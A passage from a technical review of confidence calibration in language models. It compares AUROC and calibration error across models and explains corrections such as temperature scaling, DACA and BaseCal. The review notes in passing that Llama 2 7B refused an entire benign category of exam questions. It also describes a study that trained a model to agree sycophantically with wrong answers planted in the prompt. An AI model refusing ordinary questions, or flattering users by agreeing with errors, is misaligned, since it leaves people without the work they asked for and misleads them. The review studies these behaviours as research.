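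AUROC had a correlation of 0.83 with accuracy and 0.58 with model size. There were large exceptions to the link with accuracy. SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were equally accurate, but their AUROCs differed by 16 percentage points. A model's accuracy is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its AUROC.

Lucky guesses may explain part of the link. Suppose a model knows some answers, guesses at random on the rest, and always has higher confidence when it knows. Its lucky guesses look the same as its unlucky ones, so even this ideal confidence score cannot reach an AUROC of 100%. With four options, one guess in four is right. If the model's overall accuracy is $a$, lucky guesses make up $(1-a)/(3a)$ of its right answers. Each of them ties with every wrong answer and counts as half a win, so

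$$\text{AUROC} = 1 - \frac{1-a}{6a}$$

This gives 75% for a model with 40% accuracy and 97% for one with 85% accuracy. The real models in the table scored well below these values, so their probabilities did not cleanly separate knowledge from guesswork.

Maximum probability had a higher AUROC than the maximum logit for 10 of the 12 models with both scores. Maximum probability depends on how far the top logit is above the others, which the maximum logit alone doesn't show. A top logit of 20 is strong evidence for an answer if the next highest is 10, but not if it is 19.5. Even so, the maximum logit did better for SOLAR and slightly better for Mixtral.

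### Calibration did not clearly improve with accuracy

The models' probabilities were much less useful as estimates of the chance that an answer was right. Plaut and colleagues found that most of the models were clearly overconfident, as earlier work on chat training would suggest. They found no significant correlation between accuracy and calibration error (r = −0.21, p = 0.47). But with only 14 models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.67 to 0.36, so the more accurate models may have been somewhat better calibrated.

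Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating the Confidence of Large Language Models by Eliciting Fidelity*, found similarly concerning calibration errors in two chat models. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the ECE of the token probabilities was between 0.15 and 0.23 for Llama 2 7B and between 0.06 and 0.18 for Baichuan 2 13B. Both models had their largest error on TruthfulQA, where their accuracy was also lowest.

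### Why WinoGrande was harder

Averaged over the 14 models, the AUROC of maximum probability was between 66.6% and 71.9% on four of the benchmarks but only 57.9% on WinoGrande. Plaut and colleagues suggest that WinoGrande's questions are designed to trick models. They argue that the benchmark is not harder in general, because the models' average accuracy on it, 59.3%, was similar to their accuracy on the other benchmarks.

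But WinoGrande questions have only two options, so an accuracy of 59.3% is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. On MMLU, which has four options, the models averaged 54.4%, while guessing gives 25%. With two options, the formula for the ideal confidence score's AUROC becomes $1 - (1-a)/(2a)$, which gives only 66% at an accuracy of 59.3%. With four options, the same accuracy would give 89%.

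Lucky guesses don't fully explain SOLAR's low AUROC on WinoGrande. SOLAR answered 69.2% of the questions correctly, which would allow an AUROC of 78%, but its AUROC was only 55.1%. GPT-4 Turbo did much better, with an accuracy of 83.7% and an AUROC of 77.7%.

### Abstaining with 20 labelled questions

Plaut and colleagues also tested whether maximum probability could help a model decide when to abstain. A right answer earned 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −1 or −2. They drew 20 labelled questions at random, found the probability threshold that scored best on them, and applied it to the rest. Scores in the table are points per 100 questions.

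| Model | Points for a wrong answer | Score without abstaining | Score with abstaining | Share abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | −1 | −19.0 | −6.4 | 37.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | −2 | −78.5 | −6.6 | 87.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | −1 | 17.1 | 23.5 | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | −2 | −24.3 | 10.3 | 52.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | −1 | 56.8 | 56.8 | 0% |
| Llama 3 70B | −2 | 35.2 | 46.5 | 42.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −1 | 73.3 | 73.6 | 9.6% |
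| GPT-4 Turbo | −2 | 60.0 | 65.2 | 9.6% |

Weak models improved the most, but their improvements are easy to misread. Llama 2 7B still scored below 0 with its threshold, so it would have done better by never answering, which scores 0. Llama 3 8B is a better example of the benefit of abstaining, because its score went from clearly negative to positive.

Strong models gained little with the milder penalty because abstaining also gives up right answers. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and a wrong answer loses $c$ points, answering scores $p - c(1-p)$ points on average. This is positive only when $p$ is above $c/(1+c)$, which is one half for a 1-point penalty and two thirds for a 2-point penalty. A strong model is right less than half the time on only a few groups of questions, so it gains little by abstaining.

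GPT-4 Turbo shows the difference, because it abstained equally often under both penalties. Its scores imply that it withheld about five right answers and five wrong ones per 100 questions. With a 1-point penalty, the points it lost and saved by abstaining nearly cancelled out. With a 2-point penalty, avoiding the five errors saved twice as many points. Llama 3 70B abstained far more often under the 2-point penalty. Its score implies that it gave about 54 right and 4 wrong answers per 100 questions, compared with 78 and 22 if it had answered them all. It avoided most of its errors but withheld almost a third of its right answers.

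Using more labelled questions to choose the threshold would have made little difference. When Plaut and colleagues used half of all the questions, Llama 3 70B's score with the milder penalty rose only from 56.2 to 57.7. Using fewer was riskier. With ten questions and the harsher penalty, abstaining lowered Mixtral's score from 7.1 to 4.9, while with 20 it raised the score to 15.8.

Results on single benchmarks were also less reliable than the averages. On ARC-Challenge, Mistral 7B abstained on 40% of the questions under the milder penalty, and its score fell from 41.9 to 35.2. Twenty labels can give a useful threshold, but an unrepresentative sample can make the system score lower than it would by answering every question. Plaut and colleagues did not test binned entropy, which would need more labels.

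### When the first token is not the answer

Plaut and colleagues looked for the model's answer anywhere in its response. Many evaluations instead use the option probabilities at the first token, which can misidentify the model's answer if the response starts with other text.

*My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the option letter with the highest first-token probability to the answer the model then wrote. On MMLU, the two differed for 9.0% of questions with Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% with Llama 2 7B. Llama 2 7B's accuracy was 41.0% when graded on its written answers but 34.9% when graded on its first tokens. Some of the mismatch came from refusals. Llama 2 7B refused every question in MMLU's "moral scenarios" category, although an evaluator could still read off a most probable letter.

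Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Look at the Text*, identified simpler causes. Llama 2 models began their responses with a space, and Gemma 7B usually began with "Answer:". Gemma's first-token choice differed from its written answer on 56.8% of MMLU questions. Its accuracy was 30.2% when scored by the first token and 50.8% when scored by the written answer. Reading a later token made the choices only slightly more stable when the questions changed.

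In such cases, the maximum probability is a confidence score for an answer that the model did not give. An evaluator can detect this by comparing the most probable letter with the written answer on a sample of questions.

### Prompt format

Including an example answer in the prompt to show the desired format can distort the probabilities. Wang, Ma and colleagues gave Llama 2 70B a made-up question with the answer "C" before a set of opinion questions. C then had the highest first-token probability about 85% of the time, compared with 32% when the prompt told the model to start its answer with a letter.

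Asking the model to reason before it answers causes a more drastic failure. In Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, five chat models with 3 to 8 billion parameters averaged 79.6% on ARC-Challenge when they answered directly. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, their measured accuracy fell to 14.2%, because the scoring program still read only the first character. Karmakar and Chatterjee then added "Final answer:" to the end of the same responses and had the models write one letter, which raised accuracy to 80.8%. The models' reasoning had not harmed their answers. (A letter's probability after a written argument also depends on that argument, a complication that matters most for reasoning models.)

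Karmakar and Chatterjee also found that renormalising changed the ECE by 0.149 on average over 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt. In the most extreme case, the ECE fell from 0.891 to 0.066. Calibration results for the same model can therefore differ widely depending only on how researchers handle the remaining probability.

Plaut and colleagues found that the prompt hardly mattered, but their two prompts were very similar, so the finding may not apply to larger changes. Karmakar and Chatterjee tried four prompts on ARC-Challenge, including one that added solved examples. Accuracy differed between the best and worst prompts by 5 percentage points for Phi-4-mini and by 37 for Gemma 3 4B.

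### Option letters and their order

A model may also favour a letter regardless of the option's content. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found this bias in many of the 20 models they tested. Moving every right answer on MMLU to position A raised Llama 30B's accuracy from 53.1% to 68.2%, while moving them all to D lowered it to 41.2%. GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured C. Its accuracy was 74.2% when the right answers were all at C and 60.9% when they were all at D.

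Zheng and colleagues tested whether the letters or the positions of the options caused the bias. They first shuffled the letters, so that B could label the first option, and the bias hardly changed. When they removed the letters, the bias fell sharply for most models. For GPT-3.5 Turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across the four answer positions fell from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points. The letters were the main cause, although position also mattered for some models. Replacing the capital letters with lower-case letters or numbers did not solve the problem.

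Zheng and colleagues model the probability of each letter as proportional to the product of two numbers: the model's general preference for the letter and its probability for the option's content. A small example shows how this affects confidence. Suppose the content probabilities are 0.55 for one option and 0.15 for each of the other three, and the model's preferences are 0.40 for A and 0.20 for each of B, C and D. If the favoured option is at A, its probability becomes

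$$\frac{0.40 \times 0.55}{0.40 \times 0.55 + 3 \times 0.20 \times 0.15} = 0.71$$

At any other letter, the maximum probability is 0.48. The model chooses the same option each time, but a threshold of 0.6 would accept the answer in one position and reject it in the others. The option's position therefore adds noise to the confidence ranking even when it does not change any answers.

One remedy is to ask the question several times, moving the options along by one place each time, and average each option's probabilities. In the example, this gives 0.54, close to the original 0.55. However, a four-option question then needs four runs. Zheng and colleagues also developed PriDe, a method that needs less computation and no labelled questions. It estimates the letter preferences by rearranging the options in a small share of the questions, such as 5%, and removes the effect of those preferences from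 the rest.

Written answers are often more stable than first-token choices. When Wang, Hu and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the options, the entropy of Gemma 7B's choices was 0.87 bits when measured from the first token and 0.56 bits when measured from the written answer. For Mistral 7B, which nearly always starts its answer with the option letter, both values were 0.52 bits. Some of the apparent letter bias therefore comes from measuring the first token instead of the written answer.

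### Tests on newer models

Newer tests neither confirm nor overturn the link between accuracy and AUROC, partly because researchers can't always get the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark about the morals of fables, reports that these probabilities were unavailable for Gemini Flash 2.0, Claude 3.5, o3-mini and DeepSeek R1.

Another obstacle is that accurate models leave few errors to rank. Madrid-García, Benavent and colleagues (2026), in *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, tested models that return a probability for each option without writing any text. On 172 questions from Spanish medical examinations, in Spanish and English, the results were:

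| Model | Accuracy (Spanish, English) | AUROC (Spanish, English) |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 93.0%, 91.9% | 90.4%, 91.6% |
| Clef | 91.9%, 93.0% | 85.1%, 78.9% |

Jev and Clef both usually gave higher probability to right answers than to wrong ones. Jev separated the two better, at almost the same accuracy, but each model made only 12 to 14 errors per language, so the difference is uncertain. GPT-6 Luna, used in the same way, made just four errors in each language, too few for a reliable AUROC.

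The same study shows that a threshold that works well on one test can be too lenient on another. Of Jev's examination answers with a probability of at least 0.90, 98.5% were right. On 52 harder diagnostic cases with 5 to 18 options, Jev's overall accuracy fell to 50%, and only 11 of the 13 answers that met the same threshold were right. GPT-6 Luna got 21 of 22 such answers right.

In *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026) tested open models, including Qwen3.5 and Gemma 3, on 7,731 facts such as where a person died. They put each candidate answer into a sentence, computed the probability of the whole sentence, and applied a softmax across the candidates. They compared three confidence scores, which were the maximum probability, its margin over the second-best candidate, and an average over five wordings of the sentence. The average counts a wording as zero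 if it leads to a different answer. They measured calibration error with equal-size bins.

| Model and measure (lower is better) | Maximum | Margin | Average over five wordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, calibration error | 0.193 | 0.117 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 3 12B, Brier score | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.084 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, calibration error | 0.086 | 0.040 | 0.048 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Brier score | 0.130 | 0.126 | 0.076 |
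| Qwen3.5 9B, calibration error | 0.114 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| Qwen3.5 9B, Brier score | 0.155 | 0.146 | 0.095 |

The margin is never higher than the maximum, so it reduces overconfidence. That does not make it better at ranking answers, and the Brier scores for Llama and Qwen improved only slightly. On a second benchmark, FACTOR, the margin had a higher calibration error than the maximum for all the Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 models tested. For Qwen3.5 9B, the error was 0.544 with the margin and 0.284 with the maximum. The maximum was probably already too low on FACTOR, so using a lower score increased the error.

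Averaging over five wordings gave much better Brier scores, but it needs five times as many runs. The comparison is also not quite equal. When the wordings led to different answers, Kissling and colleagues kept the answer with the lowest confidence, so the averaged score was not always for the same answer as the other two methods' scores.

Unlike Plaut and colleagues, Kissling and colleagues found that calibration error generally fell as accuracy rose. They did not report AUROC, so their results do not show whether more accurate models are also better at ranking their right answers above their wrong ones.

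Two other studies cast doubt on whether the link holds generally. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026), which used token probabilities on factual questions, the least accurate model's confidence scores were the most informative about whether its answers were right. *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) reports AUROCs on MMLU of 80.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 70.8% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 71.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, all below the 85.2% that the much older GPT-4 Turbo reached in Plaut and colleagues' MMLU test. However, the newer figures use confidences taken from the models' replies, so they may reflect how well the models report their confidence more than how informative their token probabilities are.

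## Can the maximum probability be read as the chance of being right?

For most chat models, the maximum probability can't be read as the chance of being right. Plaut and colleagues found that chat models are usually overconfident, which means that answers with a maximum probability of 0.9 are right less than 90% of the time. The maximum probability is much closer to the chance of being right when base models answer multiple-choice questions with a letter. Several methods correct much of a chat model's overconfidence, but they need labelled questions or a base model.

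### Results from 2020 to 2023

Three early results are now only of historical interest because the models are long out of date, but later work tried to explain the pattern in those results.

Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested T5, BART and GPT-2, models with 0.4 to 11 billion parameters. They computed the probability of each candidate answer's full text and renormalised over the candidates. All the models were poorly calibrated. On a group of multiple-choice benchmarks, the 3-billion-parameter T5 had an ECE of 0.231. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 with extra training on question answering, had an ECE of 0.095 on the same benchmarks and 0.222 on a harder test, where it was right 43.7% of the time. Most of its confidences were close to 0 or 1. Asked which process produces oxygen and sugar, one model gave "respiration" a probability that rounded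 to 1.00. (Jiang and colleagues included every candidate answer in the ECE, so their values are not comparable with those for top answers only.)

Two years later, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. They tested Anthropic's base models, which had up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice tests when the prompt listed the options with letters and the model answered with a letter. Without listed options, a model has to divide its probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington". Calibration improved with model size and with solved examples in the prompt, but worsened when "none of the above" replaced one of the options. The answer format may explain part of the difference from the 2020 result,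 since Jiang and colleagues scored the text of each answer instead of its letter.

The third result came from OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023). *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that base models are well calibrated and that further training, especially with human feedback, makes them overconfident. The degree of overconfidence varied between models. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that, on US medical licensing exam questions, answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5's answers with a similar probability were right only 55% of the time.

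Newer open models follow the same pattern. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared base and chat versions of three models on MMLU-Redux, a revision of MMLU, and on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge.

| Model | Accuracy on MMLU-Redux (base, chat) | ECE on MMLU-Redux (base, chat) | ECE on CommonsenseQA (base, chat) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 77.2%, 82.5% | 0.031, 0.127 | 0.061, 0.136 |
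| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.4%, 70.9% | 0.021, 0.253 | 0.036, 0.210 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 75.7%, 80.3% | 0.053, 0.166 | 0.135, 0.169 |

The base version was better calibrated in all six comparisons. But Ministral's base model had an ECE of 0.135 on CommonsenseQA, so base models are not always well calibrated.

### Why predicting text should produce calibration

During pretraining, a model's loss on each token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. Training adjusts the model to lower the average loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) explains why this should lead to calibration.

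Suppose a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on many questions but is right on only 60% of them. If it gave these answers a probability of $q$ instead, and scaled the other answers' probabilities to fit, its average loss would be a constant plus

$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q)$$

When the accuracy is 0.6, the average log loss is 0.696 if the model's probability $q$ is 0.7 and falls to its minimum of 0.673 if $q$ is 0.6. For any accuracy, the loss is lowest when the probability equals the accuracy. A miscalibrated model could therefore lower its loss through an adjustment that depends only on its confidence. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no such adjustment would lower its loss.

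The rest of their argument is partly conjecture. They assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. The adjustment should be easy to learn for a one-letter answer, because the confidence is just a next-token probability. With a longer answer, the model has to change the probability of its first word according to how likely the finished answer is to mean, say, "Paris". It can do this only if it can compute, from the question alone, how likely it is to give each possible answer. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small extra computation is then enough to make the adjustment, but they do not prove that training finds it.

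The theory predicts calibration for an answer's meaning, regardless of wording. To measure this, an evaluator samples many answers at temperature 1, groups those with the same meaning, and uses the largest group's share as the confidence. For one-letter answers, this share approaches the maximum probability as the number of samples grows. The prediction applies to the average over questions that resemble the training text, so it does not guarantee calibration on trick questions. Nakkiran and colleagues expect TruthfulQA to be an exception for this reason, although Kadavath and colleagues found their largest models well calibrated on it when the options had letters. The theory does not cover discrimination.

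The mechanism can fail in two cases. If developers train a model on an objective other than prediction loss, as in preference training and reinforcement learning, there is no reason to expect calibration. If the model writes out a chain of thought, it usually can't predict its final answer before it has worked through the problem.

### Tests of the theory

Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 experiments on base and chat models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, including Qwen, Llama and Mistral. They used two trivia benchmarks and two sets of maths problems, all with open-ended answers. Each model answered in a word or phrase, in a sentence, or after a chain of thought. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped them by meaning.

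Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with fewer than a billion parameters. Calibration error was unrelated to accuracy. Many of the chat models were miscalibrated, usually through overconfidence. Among three versions of Mistral 7B, the base model and a version fine-tuned on example answers were better calibrated than a version that had preference training after the fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on example answers uses prediction loss, as base training does.

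Chains of thought made even base models poorly calibrated on maths, although they were well calibrated on the same problems when they answered immediately. On the school maths benchmark GSM8K, they became underconfident. The most common of the 50 answers was almost always right, but its share was well below 100%.

To test the mechanism more directly, Nakkiran and colleagues trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models. Each add-on had to predict the distribution of its model's answers from the question alone. Models whose add-ons predicted this distribution more accurately were better calibrated. This is the most specific support for the theory, because the other results would also fit a simpler explanation, that any further training or reasoning disturbs the probabilities. However, the test covered only one model family and one benchmark.

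### Why further training makes models overconfident

Reinforcement learning rewards answers instead of probabilities. Suppose four options have chances of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 of being right. A model that samples each option with that probability is right 0.36 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 42% of the time. A model that always picks the first option is right 60% of the time. If each right answer earns one point, training therefore pushes the first option's probability towards 1, although its chance of being right is still 0.6.

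Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, which limits the effect. If $p_i$ is an option's starting probability, $r_i$ is its average reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty, the probabilities that maximize reward minus penalty are

$$q_i = \frac{p_i \exp(r_i/\beta)}{\sum_j p_j \exp(r_j/\beta)}$$

In the example, the top option's probability rises from 0.60 to 0.79 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and to 0.99 when $\beta$ is 0.1. Preference training has a similar effect, but its reward depends on which answers people prefer, and those answers may be wrong.

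Measurements after each stage of training only partly support this account. Luo and colleagues tested versions of Llama 3.1 8B on medical questions. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Olmo 2 7B on TriviaQA, using the mean probability of the answer's tokens as the confidence.

| Stage of training | ECE, Llama 3.1 8B | ECE, Olmo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 0.149 | 0.163 |
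| Then preference training | 0.251 | 0.196 |
| Then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 0.252 | 0.212 |

Preference training worsened calibration in both cases. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers added little to the miscalibration, especially for Llama. But the models were already poorly calibrated after fine-tuning on example answers, so avoiding preference training and reinforcement learning is not enough to keep a model calibrated. Although this fine-tuning uses prediction loss, the result is consistent with the theory, because a low loss on the example answers does not guarantee a low loss on exam or trivia questions. Tan and colleagues list other possible causes, including biased reward models, overlap between the fine-tuning and pretraining data, and the loss of what the model had learned earlier.

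### Training a model to agree with wrong answers

Human ratings can also make a model sycophantic, meaning it agrees with users even when they are wrong. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) tested whether this harms calibration. Sahoo used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 8B to agree with wrong answers planted in the prompt. The model earned 1 point for agreeing, lost 1 for contradicting, and could earn up to half a point more for confident language. Sahoo fine-tuned a control model on correct trivia answers instead. All the models then answered 1,000 MMLU questions without planted answers.

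| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.6% | 0.097 |
| Fine-tuned on correct answers | 53.9% | 0.099 |
| Trained to agree with wrong answers | 54.9% | 0.103 |

Despite the title, calibration did not collapse. The increase from 0.097 to 0.103 was not statistically significant (p = 0.38). The training may have been too weak, since it lasted only 750 steps and the model had corrected the planted answer in two of three sample prompts beforehand. It is also unclear what kind of model the training started from. Sahoo calls it a base model but elsewhere describes it as instruction-tuned, and an instruction-tuned model may have been overconfident from the start. The study therefore gives little evidence on whether sycophancy damages calibration.

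### Temperature scaling

The most common correction is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues proposed for neural networks in 2017. It applies one temperature, $T$, to every question:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(L_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(L_j/T)}$$

1. Run the model on labelled questions and record the logits of the options.
2. For a trial value of $T$, compute the probabilities and take the negative logarithm of the right option's probability on each question.
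3. Average these losses and choose the $T$ with the lowest average.
4. Divide the logits of every new question by this $T$.

Suppose a model assigns logits of 4, 2, 1 and 0 to options A, B, C and D on each of ten labelled questions. The right answer is A on six, B on two, C on one and D on one.

| $T$ | A | B | C | D | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.29 |
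| 2 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 1.10 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 1.13 |

A temperature of 2 has the lowest loss of the three. It reduces the maximum probability from 0.83 to 0.58, close to the model's accuracy of 60%. The order of the options is the same in every row, so the model's answers and accuracy do not change.

However, temperature scaling can change the order of the questions, and therefore the AUROC, when there are more than two options. In the earlier example, one question had probabilities of 0.55, 0.15, 0.15 and 0.15, and another had 0.50, 0.50, 0 and 0. With a temperature of 2, the first question's maximum falls from 0.55 to 0.39, while the second's stays at 0.50. With two options, temperature scaling always keeps the order and is the same as Platt scaling with $b$ set to zero.

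Kadavath and colleagues found that their models trained on human feedback were fairly well calibrated on several tests after a temperature adjustment. This suggests that much of the miscalibration was a general sharpening of the probabilities, which a single temperature can undo.

Matrix scaling is a more flexible method that can also reorder the options. It multiplies the logarithms of the option probabilities by a matrix of fitted weights and adds a constant for each option. Sahoo fitted it on 200 labelled questions, and on the remaining 800 it reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 and raised accuracy from 54.3% to 57.3%.

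### DACA: a temperature without labels

If the base model is well calibrated, it can take the place of labels. The simplest approach is to choose the temperature that brings the chat model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's on unlabelled questions. Luo and colleagues show that this makes the chat model underconfident because the two models sometimes choose different answers. On those questions, the base model's probabilities describe its own choice, which is often the worse one. If the base model gives the chat model's choice less than an even share (under 25% with four options), the best temperature for that question is infinite, which pushes up the temperature chosen for the whole set.

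Their method, Disagreement-Aware Confidence Alignment (DACA), uses only the questions on which the two models agree. The results below are averages over the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each.

| Chat model | ECE, no correction | ECE, temperature scaling with labels | ECE, DACA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.164 | 0.087 | 0.084 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.237 | 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.162 | 0.086 | 0.095 |
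| Llama 3 70B | 0.129 | 0.084 | 0.078 |

The base model can come from another developer. On medical questions, DACA reduced GPT-4o's ECE from 0.212 to between 0.070 and 0.080 with each of three small open base models.

DACA matched temperature scaling here partly because each subject had few labelled questions. Kong and colleagues compared the two on other benchmarks, and temperature scaling, which uses labels, had a lower ECE every time. They also tested their own method, which needs no labels and looks for contradictions between the chat model and the base model. If the chat model gives an event a probability of 10% in half of the cases and 70% in the other half, its average is 40%. If the base model always gives 50% and is calibrated, the chat model's probabilities must be too low on average. The method makes the smallest change that removes the contradiction, which here gives 20% and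 80%.

| Chat model and benchmark | No correction | Temperature scaling with labels | DACA | Kong and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.127 | 0.043 | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.253 | 0.036 | 0.045 | 0.134 |
| Ministral 3 8B, MMLU-Redux | 0.166 | 0.045 | 0.091 | 0.022 |
| Qwen3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.136 | 0.027 | 0.063 | 0.064 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.210 | 0.047 | 0.074 | 0.105 |
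| Ministral 3 8B, CommonsenseQA | 0.169 | 0.111 | 0.167 | 0.057 |

DACA barely helped Ministral on CommonsenseQA, where the base model was poorly calibrated. More generally, the questions on which the models agree are probably easier than the rest, so a temperature chosen from them alone could be too low.

Luo and colleagues also report that DACA helps with selective answering, because the answers above any given confidence threshold became more accurate. This does not show that DACA ranks right answers above wrong ones more reliably. DACA lowers the confidences, so fewer answers pass the threshold, and raising the threshold on the original scores could have a similar effect.

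### BaseCal: scoring the chat model's answer with the base model

DACA was designed for multiple-choice questions. Tan and colleagues developed BaseCal for short written answers as well. In the first version, BaseCal-ReEval, the chat model writes the answer, and the confidence is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. This requires running a second model on every answer.

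BaseCal-Proj avoids most of that cost. A language model computes its logits from a list of internal numbers, its final hidden state. Tan and colleagues ran both models on the same questions and answers and trained a linear function to convert the chat model's hidden states into the base model's. After that, BaseCal-Proj needs only this function and the base model's last layer. The chat model's answers do not change. These are the calibration errors for Llama 3.1 8B:

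| Benchmark | No correction | Temperature scaling with labels | BaseCal-ReEval | BaseCal-Proj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.039 |
| Natural Questions | 0.453 | 0.046 | 0.246 | 0.249 |
| WebQuestions | 0.383 | 0.093 | 0.187 | 0.209 |
| SQuAD | 0.526 | 0.091 | 0.296 | 0.313 |
| MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.034 |

Both versions reduced the error on every benchmark, but on three of the five the remaining error was about 0.2 or 0.3. With errors that large, a user could not read the confidence as the chance of being right. BaseCal also requires access to the weights of both models, which rules out most commercial chatbots. Tan and colleagues did not test it on long answers or complex reasoning.

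### Do the corrections carry over to new subjects?

| Correction | Labelled questions | Base model | On new subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Needed | Not needed | The temperature may be wrong |
| DACA | Not needed | Needed to choose the temperature | Can choose a new temperature from unlabelled questions |
| Kong and colleagues' method | Not needed | Needed to fit the correction | Can fit a new correction on unlabelled questions |
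| BaseCal-ReEval | Not needed | Needed for every answer | Has nothing to refit |
| BaseCal-Proj | Not needed | Needed for training, then only its last layer | Error stayed about the same on average |

The best temperature depends on how overconfident the model is on the labelled questions, which varies by subject. Jiang and colleagues fitted a temperature on some benchmarks and applied it to others, along with other corrections. The fitted temperature was 1.35, but the best value for the new benchmarks was 1.13, so the model became underconfident. Without the other post-training corrections, temperature scaling still helped, reducing the ECE on the new benchmarks from 0.057 to 0.049. A single temperature also can't correct a model that is overconfident only on unfamiliar subjects.

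Tan and colleagues tested transfer between the four written-answer benchmarks, again with Llama 3.1 8B. Temperature scaling's ECE was 0.089 higher on average when it was fitted on one benchmark and tested on another than when it was fitted and tested on the same one. BaseCal-Proj's average ECE hardly changed. They conclude that BaseCal-Proj generalizes better, but its error was already much higher when the benchmark stayed the same. Adding the average changes to the errors in the table gives about 0.15 for temperature scaling and 0.20 for BaseCal-Proj. Labels from a different benchmark were therefore still more useful, on average, than the base model, and labels from the same benchmark lowered the average error further, to 0.06.

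## How do the two scores work when the answer is free text?

When a model answers in its own words, there is no short list of options to compare. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{25}$ possible five-token answers, too many to list and compute an entropy over. The free-text version of maximum probability instead combines the token probabilities of the one answer the model gave. For the free-text version of entropy, the evaluator has the model answer several times and measures how much the answers differ.

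### Combining the token probabilities of one answer

Let $p_t$ be the probability the model gave to token $t$ of its answer, and let $H_t$ be the entropy of the whole next-token distribution at that point. For an answer of $T$ tokens, four common scores are:

$$\text{sequence probability} = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_t \qquad \text{average log-probability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_t$$

$$\text{least likely token} = \min_t \, p_t \qquad \text{mean token entropy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

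Perplexity is the exponential of minus the average log-probability, so it ranks answers the same way. The exponential of the average log-probability is easier to interpret because it is a typical probability per token.

The table compares three invented answers. Each token has one alternative with all the remaining probability, except the token at 0.40, which has two alternatives at 0.30 each.

| Token probabilities | Sequence probability | Typical probability per token | Least likely token | Mean token entropy (nats) |
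|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| One at 0.99, one at 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| Nine at 0.99, one at 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.16 |

Sequence probability falls as an answer gets longer, as the first row illustrates. Each of the ten tokens has a probability of 0.95, but their product is about 0.60, and for a hundred such tokens it would be 0.006. A threshold of 0.5 would accept the short answer and reject the long one, even though every token in both has the same probability.

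Averaging removes this effect, but it can hide one doubtful token among many easy ones. The third row could be a sentence in which only a name is in doubt. Its nine easy tokens give it a higher typical probability than the two-token answer and the lowest mean token entropy of the three. It ranks last by both sequence probability and the probability of its least likely token.

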